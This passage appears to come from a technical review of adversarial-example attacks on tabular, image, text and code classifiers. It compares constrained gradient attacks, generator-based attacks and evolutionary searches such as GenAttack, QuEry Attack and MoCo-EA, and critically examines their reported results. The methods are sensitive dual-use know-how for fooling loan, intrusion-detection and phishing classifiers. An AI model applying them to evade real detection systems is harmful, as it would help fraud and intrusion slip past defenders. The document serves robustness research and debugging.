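The attack follows the gradient of the whole expression, so each step should raise the model's error and reduce the rule violations. This only works if the penalties have helpful slopes, so Simonetto and colleagues include only the convex ones. These are bowl-shaped, so moving downhill leads to the bottom. A separate repair function handles the other rules by changing the columns directly.

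On the loan data, C-PGD often produced rows that satisfied the rules, but those rows seldom fooled the network. On CTU-13, it fooled the network less often than PGD and still produced no valid rows.

Simonetto and colleagues blame the 360 relations between the CTU-13 columns. Each relation adds a term to the attack's loss, and the gradients of these terms can point in opposite directions. For example, suppose the model's loss has a slope of 0.8 with respect to one column, and three broken rules add slopes of −1, 1 and −1. The total is −0.2, so the attack lowers the column, which reduces the model's error. The row may also remain invalid, because the rules' slopes conflict with each other. This explanation fits the drop in wrong answers from 100% to 17.57%, but they didn't test it by removing rules.

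### Better steps and exact repairs

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that C-PGD was also a poor optimiser. It shortened its steps on a fixed schedule, whether or not the loss was rising, and always started from the original row. They also thought that it could get stuck among invalid rows because it didn't check the rules between steps. (The 2021 paper is unclear on this last point. Its formula has a repair in every step, but its introduction describes the repair as something done afterwards.)

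C-PGD's step-size schedule may have been a large part of the problem. It took ten steps in the 2024 experiments. In the published formula, the first step is a tenth of the allowed distance, and each later step is a tenth as long as the one before. If the steps had those lengths, all ten together covered about 11% of the allowed distance.

Their replacement, CAPGD, makes four changes:

- It adapts its step size by the same rule as APGD, the image attack in AutoAttack.
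- It adds momentum. Each move combines three-quarters of the new step with one-quarter of the previous move, so the attack changes direction less abruptly.
- After every step, a repair operator recalculates any column that a rule defines in terms of others.
- It runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random point within the allowed distance.

The repair operator solves the problem with the invented loan. If a step changes the term to 60 months, the operator writes 222.44 into the instalment column, so the attack doesn't have to reach that number by following a gradient. The operator can only repair rules of the form "this column equals that expression". A rule that one column must not exceed another doesn't determine a value, so CAPGD still handles it with a penalty.

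Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD on five neural networks for each of four datasets. The datasets were LCLD, CTU, the web addresses and WiDS, which contains records of intensive care patients and whether they survived. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack. An invalid row counts as a failed attack.

| Network | Web addresses | LCLD | WiDS | CTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 93.6% → 10.9% | 69.5% → 27.1% | 75.5% → 48.0% | 95.3% → 95.3% |
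| RLN | 94.4% → 12.6% | 68.3% → 0.2% | 77.5% → 61.8% | 97.8% → 97.8% |
| VIME | 92.5% → 56.3% | 67.0% → 2.6% | 72.3% → 51.4% | 95.1% → 95.1% |
| STG | 93.3% → 72.6% | 66.4% → 55.5% | 77.6% → 65.1% | 95.3% → 95.3% |
| TabNet | 93.4% → 19.3% | 67.4% → 6.3% | 79.7% → 10.2% | 96.1% → 96.1% |

C-PGD never lowered accuracy by more than five points on these networks, and it had no effect on LCLD.

The comparison also included LowProFool, an earlier gradient attack designed to avoid changing the columns a human expert would check first. It gives each column an importance weight vᵢ and measures the size of a change d as √(Σ(vᵢdᵢ)²), so the same change counts as larger in a more important column. LowProFool handles only continuous columns and ignores the relations between them, so its poor result here is weak evidence against weighting the columns.

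Across all the datasets and networks combined, CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 starting rows where the two older attacks, C-PGD and LowProFool, both failed. It also succeeded on all 132 rows that C-PGD solved and all three that LowProFool solved, so someone debugging a network has no obvious reason to run the older attacks as well.

The four changes helped on different datasets. On LCLD, removing the repair operator raised TabNet's accuracy under attack from 6.3% to 30.4% and VIME's from 2.6% to 17.9%. On the web addresses and WiDS, removing it made almost no difference, perhaps because few of their rules define a column exactly. The adaptive step mattered more there. Without it, TabNet's accuracy on WiDS was 42.3% instead of 10.2%.

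None of this helped on CTU, where CAPGD found no adversarial rows for any of the five networks, even with as many as 100 steps. MOEVA found some for three of the networks, so a developer who ran only CAPGD would have wrongly concluded that all five were robust.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes CaFA, a gradient attack that mines rules from the data so that nobody has to write them by hand. CaFA then runs a version of PGD and moves the result to a row that obeys the rules. Djilani and colleagues couldn't use it in their experiments because the mining tool doesn't handle large numbers of rules.

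### Generators that repair their own rows

Some of the earliest attacks on tables used trained generators, according to the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Their main appeal is realism, since a network trained on real rows might keep related columns consistent without anyone listing the rules. In practice, ordinary table generators often break those rules.

Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, converted four such generators into attacks. Three are GANs (WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN) and the fourth, TVAE, is a variational autoencoder. As in AdvGAN, the generator receives a real example instead of random noise, and its training loss combines three parts:

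total loss = generator's own loss − α·(target model's loss) + β·(size of the change).

They then added a repair layer, which checks each row against a list of rules, mostly linear inequalities, and makes a small correction when the row breaks one. For example, a customer's average transaction can't exceed their largest one. If the generator outputs an average of 120 and a maximum of 100, the layer can lower the average to 100. It works through the columns in a set order, which determines whether it changes the average or the maximum. The layer can run both during and after training, so that the generator learns with the corrections in place, or only after training, when the generator produces rows.

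The targets were three neural networks on each of four datasets: the web addresses, WiDS, Heloc (home equity loans) and FSP (faults in steel plates). An attack succeeded if the row it produced was valid, close enough to the original and misclassified. The table shows the range of results across the three networks for the two gradient attacks and for WGAN, the only generator that did consistently well.

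| Data | Errors without an attack | WGAN, no repair | WGAN, best version | C-PGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 4–9% | 32–73% | 34–73% | 62–94% | 59–83% |
| WiDS | 19–22% | 2–4% | 16–22% | 45–61% | 41–53% |
| Heloc | 26–28% | 31–34% | 77–95% | 27–31% | 30–38% |
| FSP | 24–37% | 20–30% | 50–73% | 23–45% | 25–46% |

The first column of figures is the baseline, the network's error rate on unchanged rows. A success rate below it is no evidence of a working attack. On WiDS, none of the generators beat the baseline. CTGAN and TVAE, both designed specifically for tables, also stayed below it on the web addresses. A generator can score below the baseline if its changes are too large, break a rule or happen to correct one of the network's errors.

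Repair made the biggest difference on Heloc. Against one network, WGAN's success rate rose from 31% to 93% when the layer corrected the finished rows. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report how many rows broke a rule, but the layer changes only invalid rows, so at least 62% of the unrepaired rows must have been invalid. Across all the generators, networks and datasets, repair after training raised the success rate in 38 of 48 cases. Repairing rows during training as well raised it in 37, so training with the layer had no clear advantage.

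With repair, WGAN did far better than the gradient attacks on Heloc and FSP, where the gradient attacks barely exceeded the ordinary error rate, but worse on the other two datasets. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't explain why the results differed by dataset. They were surprised that WGAN, the oldest of the four designs, worked best.

Two inconsistencies make the exact figures uncertain. The paper gives the distance limit as 0.05 in the text but 0.5 in the results table. It also reports that C-PGD succeeded on 94% of the web addresses against an RLN network, whereas in the *Constrained Adaptive Attack* experiments C-PGD lowered an RLN network's accuracy on the same data only from 94.4% to 92.8%. Different settings, such as the step schedule, could explain this gap. C-PGD may therefore be a better attack than the 2024 comparison with CAPGD suggests, at least on data with few rules.

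### Moving through a VAE's codes

He and colleagues used a VAE without training it to attack anything. A VAE has an encoder, which compresses a row into a short code (eight or 16 numbers in theirs), and a decoder, which turns the code back into a row. For each categorical column, the decoder gives every category a probability and outputs the most likely one, so it can't produce a mixture such as 0.4 of one category and 0.6 of another.

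One term in the VAE's training loss measures how accurately the VAE reproduces the numbers and categories. Another keeps the codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so that nearby codes tend to decode to plausible rows. A small classifier attached to the codes pushes rows of different classes toward different codes. Removing this classifier made the reconstructions worse on most measures.

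To attack a row, the method encodes it and looks for a small change δ to the code that minimises

λ·max(0, s_y − highest wrong score + κ) + ‖δ‖₂²,

where s_y is the target model's score for the correct class on the decoded row. The first term works as it does in GBDA, the attack on text, and the second keeps the code near its starting point. The search follows gradients back through the target model and the decoder for up to 300 steps.

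He and colleagues checked whether the altered rows looked like the training data. They measured each row's distance from the centre of the training codes, allowing for how the codes vary together, and called the row an outlier if the distance was too large. The table compares their attack with ordinary PGD on a standard neural network.

| Data | Categorical columns | PGD: wrong answers | PGD: outliers | VAE: wrong answers | VAE: outliers |
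|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 8 of 12 | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Phishing sites | 29 of 86 | 96.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| German credit | 11 of 19 | 89.5% | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Electricity prices | 1 of 8 | 62.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Pen strokes | 0 of 16 | 85.4% | 0.5% | 90.8% | 5.5% |
| Forest cover | 44 of 54 | 95.0% | 100% | 88.7% | 36.1% |

PGD produced almost no outliers on the electricity and pen-stroke data, where nearly all the columns are numerical, so this image method seems to work reasonably well on such tables. On the phishing and forest data, which contain many yes-or-no columns, every row PGD produced was an outlier.

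Working with codes alone isn't enough to keep the rows realistic. He and colleagues also ran PGD on the VAE's codes, and 77.4% of the phishing rows were outliers. Their own attack produced far fewer outliers, probably because it penalises every increase in distance, whereas PGD can move up to its distance limit without penalty.

With only 1,000 rows of German credit data to learn from, the VAE reproduced just 74% of the category values correctly. Each row has 11 categorical columns, so encoding and decoding a row changes about three of them on average before the attack begins. This would be a serious problem for debugging even if the attack succeeded more often, because the developer couldn't tell which changes caused the error.

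The outlier rates probably make the VAE attack look better than it is, because the same VAE produces the rows and supplies the codes used to judge them. The published formula for the outlier test also compares the distance with a cut-off that normally applies to its square. For a code of 16 numbers, the limit would be 26.3 instead of 5.1, so the test would miss many outliers. The software may apply the cut-off correctly.

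He and colleagues combine the two measures by multiplying the success rate by the share of rows that aren't outliers. The product equals the share of rows that both fool the model and aren't outliers only if success and realism are unrelated. If half the rows fool the model and half are outliers, the product is 25%, but the true share could be anything from zero to 50%.

More importantly, typical rows aren't necessarily valid. A decoder might give the invented loan a term of 60 months and an instalment of 225, which is statistically ordinary, but a bank's software would reject it because the instalment should be 222.44. The outlier test doesn't check such rules, and the attack doesn't hold any columns fixed, so its success rates aren't comparable with CAPGD's. A repair layer like the one used with WGAN could be a sensible addition.

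### Models that learn from examples in the input

Unlike the other targets, tabular foundation models are trained in advance on many synthetic tables. To classify a new row, the model reads it together with a set of labelled rows, called the context, and predicts its label without further training. Both the context and the new row pass through a neural network, so an attacker with full access can compute gradients.

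Djilani and colleagues attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with contexts of up to 10,000 rows. They changed only the row to be classified, not the context. They used CAPGD, then a combined attack called CAA, which runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. CAPGD can't run on the tree models. Accuracy in the table covers only the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as defaulted loans.

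| Model | LCLD: before, CAPGD, CAA | Web addresses: before, CAPGD, CAA | WiDS: before, CAPGD, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7%, 22.4%, 9.0% | 97.1%, 47.6%, 25.2% | 70.7%, 49.2%, 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6%, 18.5%, 10.2% | 96.7%, 82.9%, 20.2% | 75.5%, 38.2%, 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9%, –, 10.3% | 97.4%, –, 16.3% | 80.4%, –, 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6%, –, 27.5% | 95.9%, –, 48.3% | 49.3%, –, 11.0% |
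| STG | 66.0%, 56.1%, 52.6% | 93.3%, 71.5%, 56.9% | 77.6%, 64.2%, 63.6% |

The foundation models were about as easy to fool as XGBoost and much easier than STG, the most robust of the ordinary networks. On the web addresses, gradients alone made TabICL look more robust than it was, because CAPGD left its accuracy at 82.9%. The comparison leaves out the CTU data, on which CAPGD failed, because they have too many columns for either foundation model.

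Djilani and colleagues also tested the rows that fooled one model on the others. On LCLD, rows made for the VIME network reduced the random forest's accuracy to 6.5%, whereas attacking the forest directly reduced it only to 27.5%, so the direct attack had missed many adversarial rows. MOEVA's earlier results had left open why forests held up better than neural networks. At least on these loans, some of the forest's apparent robustness came from the search failing to find its errors. On the web addresses, the direct attack worked better, reducing the forest's accuracy to 48.3%, compared with 80.5% for VIME's rows.

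Gradients can help test a tree model if another model supplies them. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a small neural network to imitate each target model's probabilities, ran a version of PGD on the imitation and gave the altered rows to the real target. They tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network traffic datasets. The imitations agreed with their targets on 98% to 99% of unaltered rows.

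They also added random noise to the same rows, within the same limit on each column. The gap between how often PGD and noise change the prediction shows how much following the gradient adds. If noise changes it nearly as often as PGD does, the gradient has added little and the model is fragile in general.

On CIC-IDS2017, the first dataset, the gap for TabICL fell from 35.1 percentage points at the smallest limit, 0.05, to 0.6 points at the largest, 0.50, where both the attack and noise often fooled the model. The gap peaked at 38.0 points for TabPFN-2.5 and 38.5 for XGBoost. On N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from household devices, TabICL's gap instead rose from 0.1 points at the smallest limit to 51.4 at the largest. XGBoost's gap on N-BaIoT reached 52.0 points at a limit of 0.10, so its lack of a gradient gave it little protection.

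The noise had the same limit as the attack but was probably smaller on average. Nassiri and colleagues drew each column's noise uniformly between −ε and ε, which moves a column by ε/2 on average, while PGD tends to move many columns by the full ε. Moving every column by the full ε in a random direction would be a stricter comparison and might narrow the gaps.

Their attack also treats every column as changeable and doesn't enforce relations between columns, so some altered rows may describe traffic that no network could carry. The comparison with noise doesn't reveal this because the noisy rows have the same defect.

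## Can evolutionary search find adversarial images and text?

Evolutionary search needs only a model's outputs, so it can be used on image and text classifiers as well as tabular models. Images are harder to search because they contain many more values. MOEVA could change 28 columns in the loan data, whereas a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) calculate that ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, would need 536,406 queries to estimate one full gradient for such an image, at two queries per value.

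Random mutation doesn't have that drawback, but most of its changes cancel out, as they did in the earlier linear model. If a genetic algorithm mutates every pixel independently, its candidates may therefore get nearly identical scores, which leaves little basis for selecting among them. Most evolutionary attacks on images avoid this problem by searching over fewer numbers.

### One pixel

The one-pixel attack (2019) searches over only five numbers: a pixel's row and column, and its new red, green and blue values. Even so, a 32-by-32-pixel image has about 17 billion possible combinations, too many to try one by one.

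The attack uses differential evolution, which makes a new candidate v from three others, a, b and c, chosen at random:

v = a + F·(b − c).

F sets the length of the step and is often 0.5. Suppose a is (10, 12, 200, 40, 30), which means row 10, column 12 and a reddish colour. If b is (20, 8, 90, 60, 220) and c is (14, 16, 50, 100, 180), the new candidate is (13, 8, 220, 20, 50). It replaces an older candidate if it makes the target model give the correct class a lower probability than the older one does. Early in the search the candidates are far apart, so b − c is large and the steps are long. As the better candidates cluster together, the steps shrink without a preset schedule.

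Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper note in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) that the attack sometimes needed thousands of queries. Limiting the change to one pixel shrinks the search but rules out most of the changes that could fool the model.

### GenAttack

GenAttack can change every pixel, within a limit δ. It is a targeted attack, and t stands for the chosen wrong class:

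1. Make six copies of the image and add random noise to each.
2. Query the model on each copy and compute the fitness, log p − log(1 − p), where p is the probability of class t.
3. Keep the fittest copy unchanged. Choose parents for the other five places at random, with fitter copies more likely to be parents.
4. For each child, take every pixel value from one parent or the other.
5. Give each value a chance ρ of changing by a random amount of up to αδ, then bring it back within the limit.
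6. Repeat from step 2 until the model predicts class t.

The published formula for step 4 oddly favours the worse parent. It takes a value from the first parent with probability F₁/(F₁ + F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are the parents' fitnesses. Fitness is negative until p reaches one half, and the search succeeds once p exceeds that. If the parents have p = 0.10 and p = 0.02, their fitnesses are −2.20 and −3.89, and the better parent supplies only 36% of the values. The software may use the selection probabilities instead, which would favour the better parent.

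For large images, Alzantot and colleagues search over a smaller grid of noise and stretch it to the size of the image, so each number controls several neighbouring pixels. Their setting of 96 presumably means a grid of 96 by 96 in three colours, which has about a tenth as many numbers as the image. The smaller grid helps if neighbouring pixels affect the model in similar ways, but it excludes patterns finer than the grid.

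The other change adapts the mutation when the search gets stuck:

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ) and α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ᵏ).

Here k goes up by one whenever 100 generations pass without a better candidate. At first, about half the values change in each child, by up to 40% of the limit. Once k has gone up five times, about 30% of the values change, by up to about 24% of the limit. Large mutations help early on, but later they are more likely to spoil a good candidate than to improve it.

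The table gives the success rate and the median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Data | GenAttack | ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100%, 996 | 98%, 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5%, 804 | 93.3%, 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet, without the two changes | 100%, 97,493 | – |
| ImageNet, with both | 100%, 11,081 | 18%, 2,611,456 |

The two changes cut the queries on ImageNet by almost 90%, though Alzantot and colleagues didn't test them separately there. GenAttack's huge advantage over ZOO comes more from ZOO's inefficiency than from the strength of genetic algorithms. Two better ways of estimating gradients, also from 2018, needed 13,099 and 14,737 queries on the same ImageNet classifier, so GenAttack needed only 15% to 25% fewer queries than they did.

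### Stripes and squares

QuEry Attack, which Lapid and colleagues introduced in 2022, reduces the search by using simple shapes. It is untargeted and minimises

fitness = z_y − highest wrong score + ‖x′ − x‖₂,

where z_y is the model's raw score for the correct class, x is the original image and x′ is the altered one.

The first population consists of 70 copies of the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each colour, a stripe raises or lowers the original values by the full limit, ε. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small square filters, are especially vulnerable to such stripes. Mutation picks a random square, adds or subtracts 2ε in each colour, and brings the result back within the limit, so every value in the square ends up exactly ε above or below the original. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first squares are about 71 pixels wide, and they shrink in stages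 to about five. Crossover lays out two parents as lists of pixels and swaps the section between two random points.

The stripes and squares come from Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, which works on one image instead of a population. Comparing the two attacks therefore tests fairly directly whether a population and crossover add anything. The table shows their success rates and median query counts with a limit of 6/255, on 200 images for each network.

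| Data and network | QuEry Attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 99.5%, 276 | 99.0%, 263 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100%, 211 | 99.0%, 248 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100%, 77 | 100%, 86 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 91.0%, 428 | 95.5%, 776 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.0%, 565 | 87.0%, 449 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 95.5%, 741 | 88.5%, 890 |

On ImageNet, the two are nearly equal. QuEry Attack looks better on two of the CIFAR-10 networks, but there is reason to doubt Square Attack's results on those. On the CIFAR-10 version of Inception-v3, Square Attack's success rate was 95.5% with a limit of 6/255 but only 89.5% with a limit of 24/255. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so a well-tuned search should do at least as well with it. Square Attack may have been run with settings that didn't suit it.

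With a limit of 24/255, QuEry Attack needed a median of one query on all three ImageNet networks. Each network therefore misclassified the first striped copy of at least half the images, before any selection, crossover or mutation. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge how much the stripes contribute. With a generous limit, the starting pattern can matter more than the search.

### Does evolution beat chance?

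Square Attack makes random changes but builds on the successful ones, whereas a purely random attack starts again from the original image after every failure. Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021) compared a purely random attack with *EvoBA*, a very simple evolutionary attack without crossover. EvoBA makes 30 copies of the current image, changes one random pixel in each to a random colour, and continues from the copy for which the model gives the correct class the lowest probability.

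Both attacks could change up to 100 values, or about 33 pixels, in a CIFAR-10 image, using at most 2,000 queries. EvoBA succeeded on 100% of the images and the random attack on 69.5%. On MNIST, under different limits, the rates were 100% and 60.5%. EvoBA changed only about six pixels per CIFAR-10 image on average, while the random attack changed nearly the maximum allowed.

With fewer than 112 queries, however, the random attack had the higher success rate on CIFAR-10. It changes many pixels at once, so it quickly succeeds on the easiest images, whereas EvoBA uses 30 queries on each pixel. Evolution helped mainly with the harder images, where small gains had to accumulate.

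In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) found a similar pattern when they compared three methods. The simplest, (1+1)-ES, adds a random change to one candidate and keeps the result if it is better. Natural evolution strategies (NES) use random changes to estimate which direction improves fitness. CMA-ES draws 25 candidates at a time and uses the better ones to learn which values should change together.

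The problem of image size is especially clear with CMA-ES, which in its standard form stores a number for every pair of values. A 224 by 224 pixel image in three colours would need about 22.7 billion numbers. Qiu and colleagues instead searched over a 32 by 32 grid, which needs about 9.4 million, and then enlarged the result. The table gives each method's success rate on ResNet-50, with at most 10,000 queries per image and pixel values from 0 to 1.

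| Limit per pixel | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.13% | 35.70% | 83.53% |
| 0.03 | 48.61% | 71.01% | 99.60% |
| 0.05 | 70.68% | 89.83% | 99.87% |
| 0.09 | 95.25% | 98.94% | 100% |

At a limit of 0.05, (1+1)-ES needed a median of 17 queries, NES 19 and CMA-ES 21, so each method succeeds on about half the images within roughly 20 queries. At 0.09, the medians were one or two, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that random noise is enough. The methods differ on the remaining images and at small limits. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong class, CMA-ES succeeded 77.09% of the time, while the other two succeeded at most 6.22% of the time.

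Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES did better because it uses a population. But CMA-ES also learns which values to change together, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Crossover along a curve

Ordinary crossover may spoil good candidates, because a change that fools a network is often a pattern across many pixels, and a random mixture of two patterns may keep too little of either. *MoCo-EA* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces this mixture with a search along a curve between the parents. The method uses gradients to shape the curve, so it needs white-box access.

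Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that two parents make to the same image. The curve between them is

B(t) = (1 − t)²δ₁ + 2t(1 − t)δ_c + t²δ₂,

where t runs from 0 at one parent to 1 at the other, and the control point δ_c pulls the curve to one side. MoCo-EA produces two children from it as follows:

1. Put δ_c halfway between the parents, which makes the curve a straight line.
2. Compute the model's loss at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and move δ_c in the direction that raises the total. Do this five times.
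3. Test six points on the finished curve and keep the best from each half, bringing both back within the limit.

Suppose one parent raises a pixel by 0.02 and the other lowers it by 0.02. Ordinary crossover can only pass on one of these two values. If the gradient steps move the control point from 0 to 0.05, the middle of the curve raises the pixel by 0.025, more than either parent does. The rest of MoCo-EA is an ordinary evolutionary loop that selects candidates, occasionally mutates them and carries the best into the next generation.

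Kim and colleagues compared MoCo-EA with an otherwise identical loop that uses ordinary crossover. The table gives success rates and average query counts on undefended networks for limits on the largest change to any value, the straight-line distance and the sum of all the changes.

| Data and limit | Ordinary crossover | MoCo-EA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change | 93.3%, 12,329 | 100%, 628 |
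| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance | 6.7%, 28,052 | 100%, 513 |
| CIFAR-10, sum of changes | 56.7%, 13,966 | 100%, 375 |
| ImageNet, largest change | 83.3%, 16,446 | 100%, 375 |
| ImageNet, straight-line distance | 13.3%, 26,103 | 100%, 375 |
| ImageNet, sum of changes | 33.3%, 20,143 | 100%, 340 |

Kim and colleagues don't give the number of images, but all the percentages fit a sample of 30, in which each image accounts for 3.3 percentage points.

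The query counts include forward passes but not the backward passes that compute gradients. A full generation of MoCo-EA takes 345 forward passes and the equivalent of 225 backward ones, while the ordinary loop takes 30 forward passes. Running time includes both, and the saving in time is smaller. In the first row of the table, queries fell by 95% but time fell by 79%, from 29.4 seconds to 6.1.

The ordinary loop was also a weak baseline. Each mutation typically moved a pixel by about 2% of the allowed change, and the search used neither a coarser grid nor square-shaped changes. QuEry Attack reached 99% success on CIFAR-10 without gradients, with a median of 565 queries and a stricter limit, although it attacked a different network.

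Evolution probably contributes little to MoCo-EA's success. Under two of the three limits on ImageNet, it used exactly 375 queries for every image, which is one generation plus a check of the next population. Halving the population from 30 to 15 on CIFAR-10 left the success rate at 100% and roughly halved the queries under the largest-change limit. These networks had no defence, and five steps along the gradient seem to have been enough to fool them. A useful control would take the same five steps directly from the midpoint between two parents, without a curve, but Kim and colleagues don't report one.

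Their other experiments give little reason to think an attack on a single image needs the curve. They ran PGD twice on the same ImageNet image and joined the two results with a straight line. Every point they tested on the line fooled the classifier under two of the limits, as did 97.6% of points under the third. The curve helped when one change had to fool the classifier on two images. For two images of the same class, under the largest-change limit, 35.0% of points on a straight line fooled the classifier on both, compared with 98.9% on a curve. MoCo-EA attacks one image at a time, so this advantage doesn't apply to it.

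Kim and colleagues also report that points on the curve transfer better to new images than its end points do. On CIFAR-10, at least one of 50 points on a curve fooled the classifier on 34.7% of new images, compared with an average of 20.3% for the two end points. But the curve had 50 attempts at each image. On average, 12.7 of them succeeded, or about 25%, so the improvement per attempt was much smaller.

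On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, MoCo-EA succeeded on 40.5% of 8,703 images, AutoAttack on 40.3% and PGD on 39.6%. MoCo-EA's lead over AutoAttack was about 17 images. The gap was larger on a similarly trained ImageNet network, where MoCo-EA succeeded on 47% of images and AutoAttack on 38%, but that test used only 100 images. MoCo-EA also takes more computation than PGD, since one generation uses about seven times as many passes (forward and backward combined) as a 40-step PGD run.

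### Hidden gradients

MoCo-EA's clearest advantage over gradient attacks came when Kim and colleagues hid the gradient by putting a rounding step in front of a CIFAR-10 network. The step rounded each pixel value to the nearest 0.2. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The network still has weaknesses, though. If each pixel value can change by up to 8/255, about 31% of possible values are close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it, and the value that reaches the network then jumps by 0.2.

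MoCo-EA succeeded on 53.8% of 7,510 images and PGD on 13.5%. Because the gradient was zero, PGD couldn't leave its starting point, so its 13.5% is probably the share of images on which random noise alone succeeds. The zero gradient should also have left MoCo-EA's control point where it started. If so, the curve remained a straight line and the children were blends of their parents. Selection, blending and mutation would then explain the 53.8%. The comparison includes no ordinary evolutionary search, so we can't tell from it whether MoCo-EA's crossover helped.

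AutoAttack's reported success rate of 0.0% is hard to believe, so it is poor evidence that AutoAttack fails against hidden gradients. The standard suite includes Square Attack, which should find at least some of the images that random noise can break. Kim and colleagues don't explain the result. The run may have left out Square Attack, or the software may not have connected properly to the rounded model. In the same kind of test on 100 ImageNet images, AutoAttack and PGD both scored 17%, and MoCo-EA scored 32%.

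The 53.8% looks modest compared with what earlier gradient-free attacks achieved against similar defences. When a defence reduced images to three bits (eight levels) per colour, QuEry Attack succeeded on 96.0% of CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 6/255 and a median of 72 queries. GenAttack reached 93% against bit-depth reduction with a larger limit, even though it had to produce a particular wrong class. These tests used different networks and settings, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

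GenAttack also worked against a defence that randomly deletes half the pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Because the same image can get a different score each time, Alzantot and colleagues averaged 32 queries for every candidate. The attack succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, using a median of 5,888 evaluations, or about 188,000 queries. The limit on the change to each pixel was 0.15, three times the usual one.

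Someone debugging their own model may be able to handle rounding without evolutionary search, by keeping the rounding step when computing the output and ignoring it when computing the gradient. PGD then has a direction to follow again. Evolutionary search is more useful when nobody knows which part of the model obscures the gradient, or when a part has no obvious substitute for computing the gradient.

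### Replacing words

Text is a more natural fit for genetic algorithms than images are. A text contains far fewer words than an image has pixels, and crossover can exchange whole words without producing anything between them. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, built an attack around a routine that replaces one word:

1. Choose a word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms and skipping ones like "a" and "to".
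2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings that earlier researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. Discard any that are too far away.
3. Use a language model to keep the four that best fit the surrounding words.
4. Query the target model on each remaining option and keep the one that most raises the probability of the wrong class.

The search applies this routine to 60 copies of the original text and scores each copy by the probability of the wrong class. It chooses parents with probability proportional to their scores, and makes each child by picking each word at random from one of two parents. If one parent has "horrific acting, terrible plot" and the other has "terrible acting, horrific plot", a child can have "horrific acting, horrific plot". The routine then replaces one more word in each child. The best text passes to the next generation unchanged, and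 the search stops after at most 20 generations.

In one successful attack on a negative film review, the search changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier labelled the original negative with 78% confidence and the new version positive with 59.8% confidence. The new version still contains complaints about the acting and the plot, so the positive label is wrong.

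The attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. It also succeeded on 70% of entailment pairs, changing 23% of the words in the hypothesis. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. Alzantot and colleagues don't report a similar check for entailment, where changing one word more easily changes the correct answer.

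To test whether the population helped, they also applied the replacement routine repeatedly to a single text. This succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. But the control was weak. It chose words at random, whereas BERT-Attack did much better when it started with the most important words. It also could make far fewer queries than the genetic search, which could make about 6,000 if it ran for all 20 generations.

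The entailment attack may not need a genetic algorithm. The hypotheses average nine words, and the attack could change at most a quarter of them, or two words. With four possible replacements for each word, there are only 612 versions, so a program could test every one. A 100-word review with 20 changes has more than 10³² versions, so it does need a search algorithm.

Particle swarm search also uses a population. Each candidate moves partly towards the best version of itself so far and partly towards the best candidate in the group. This works directly on pixels. Lapid and colleagues tested such an attack on ImageNet images, and it succeeded on 95% of them at a limit of 6/255, with a median of 285 queries. A word can't move partway towards another word, so a text version has to copy some of the words from the better texts instead, much as crossover does. A fair comparison of particle swarm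 and genetic search on text would give both the same replacement words and the same number of queries. Otherwise one could do better just because its rules about synonyms were looser.

### Editing programs

A search can change the text of a program without changing what the program does. Applis, Panichella and Marang (2023), in *Searching for Quality*, tested Code2Vec, a neural network that suggests a name for a piece of Java code. They used seven edits that preserve the code's behaviour, and therefore its correct name, such as renaming a variable, adding an unused one or wrapping an expression in a condition that is always true.

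A genetic algorithm searched for the list of edits that most reduced the model's F1 score, which measures how well the words in the suggested names match those in the real ones. A random search added edits without selecting among them. In the same amount of time, the genetic algorithm lowered F1 from 0.50 to 0.40, while the random search lowered it to 0.47.

This is a better test of evolutionary search than the one on film reviews because both searches could use the same edits and had the same amount of time. The edits that survived also suggest a cause for the result. Code2Vec takes as input paths through a tree that represents the program's structure, and the genetic search favoured edits that add several branches to that tree. Renaming variables, which adds no branches, was the least common edit in its results.

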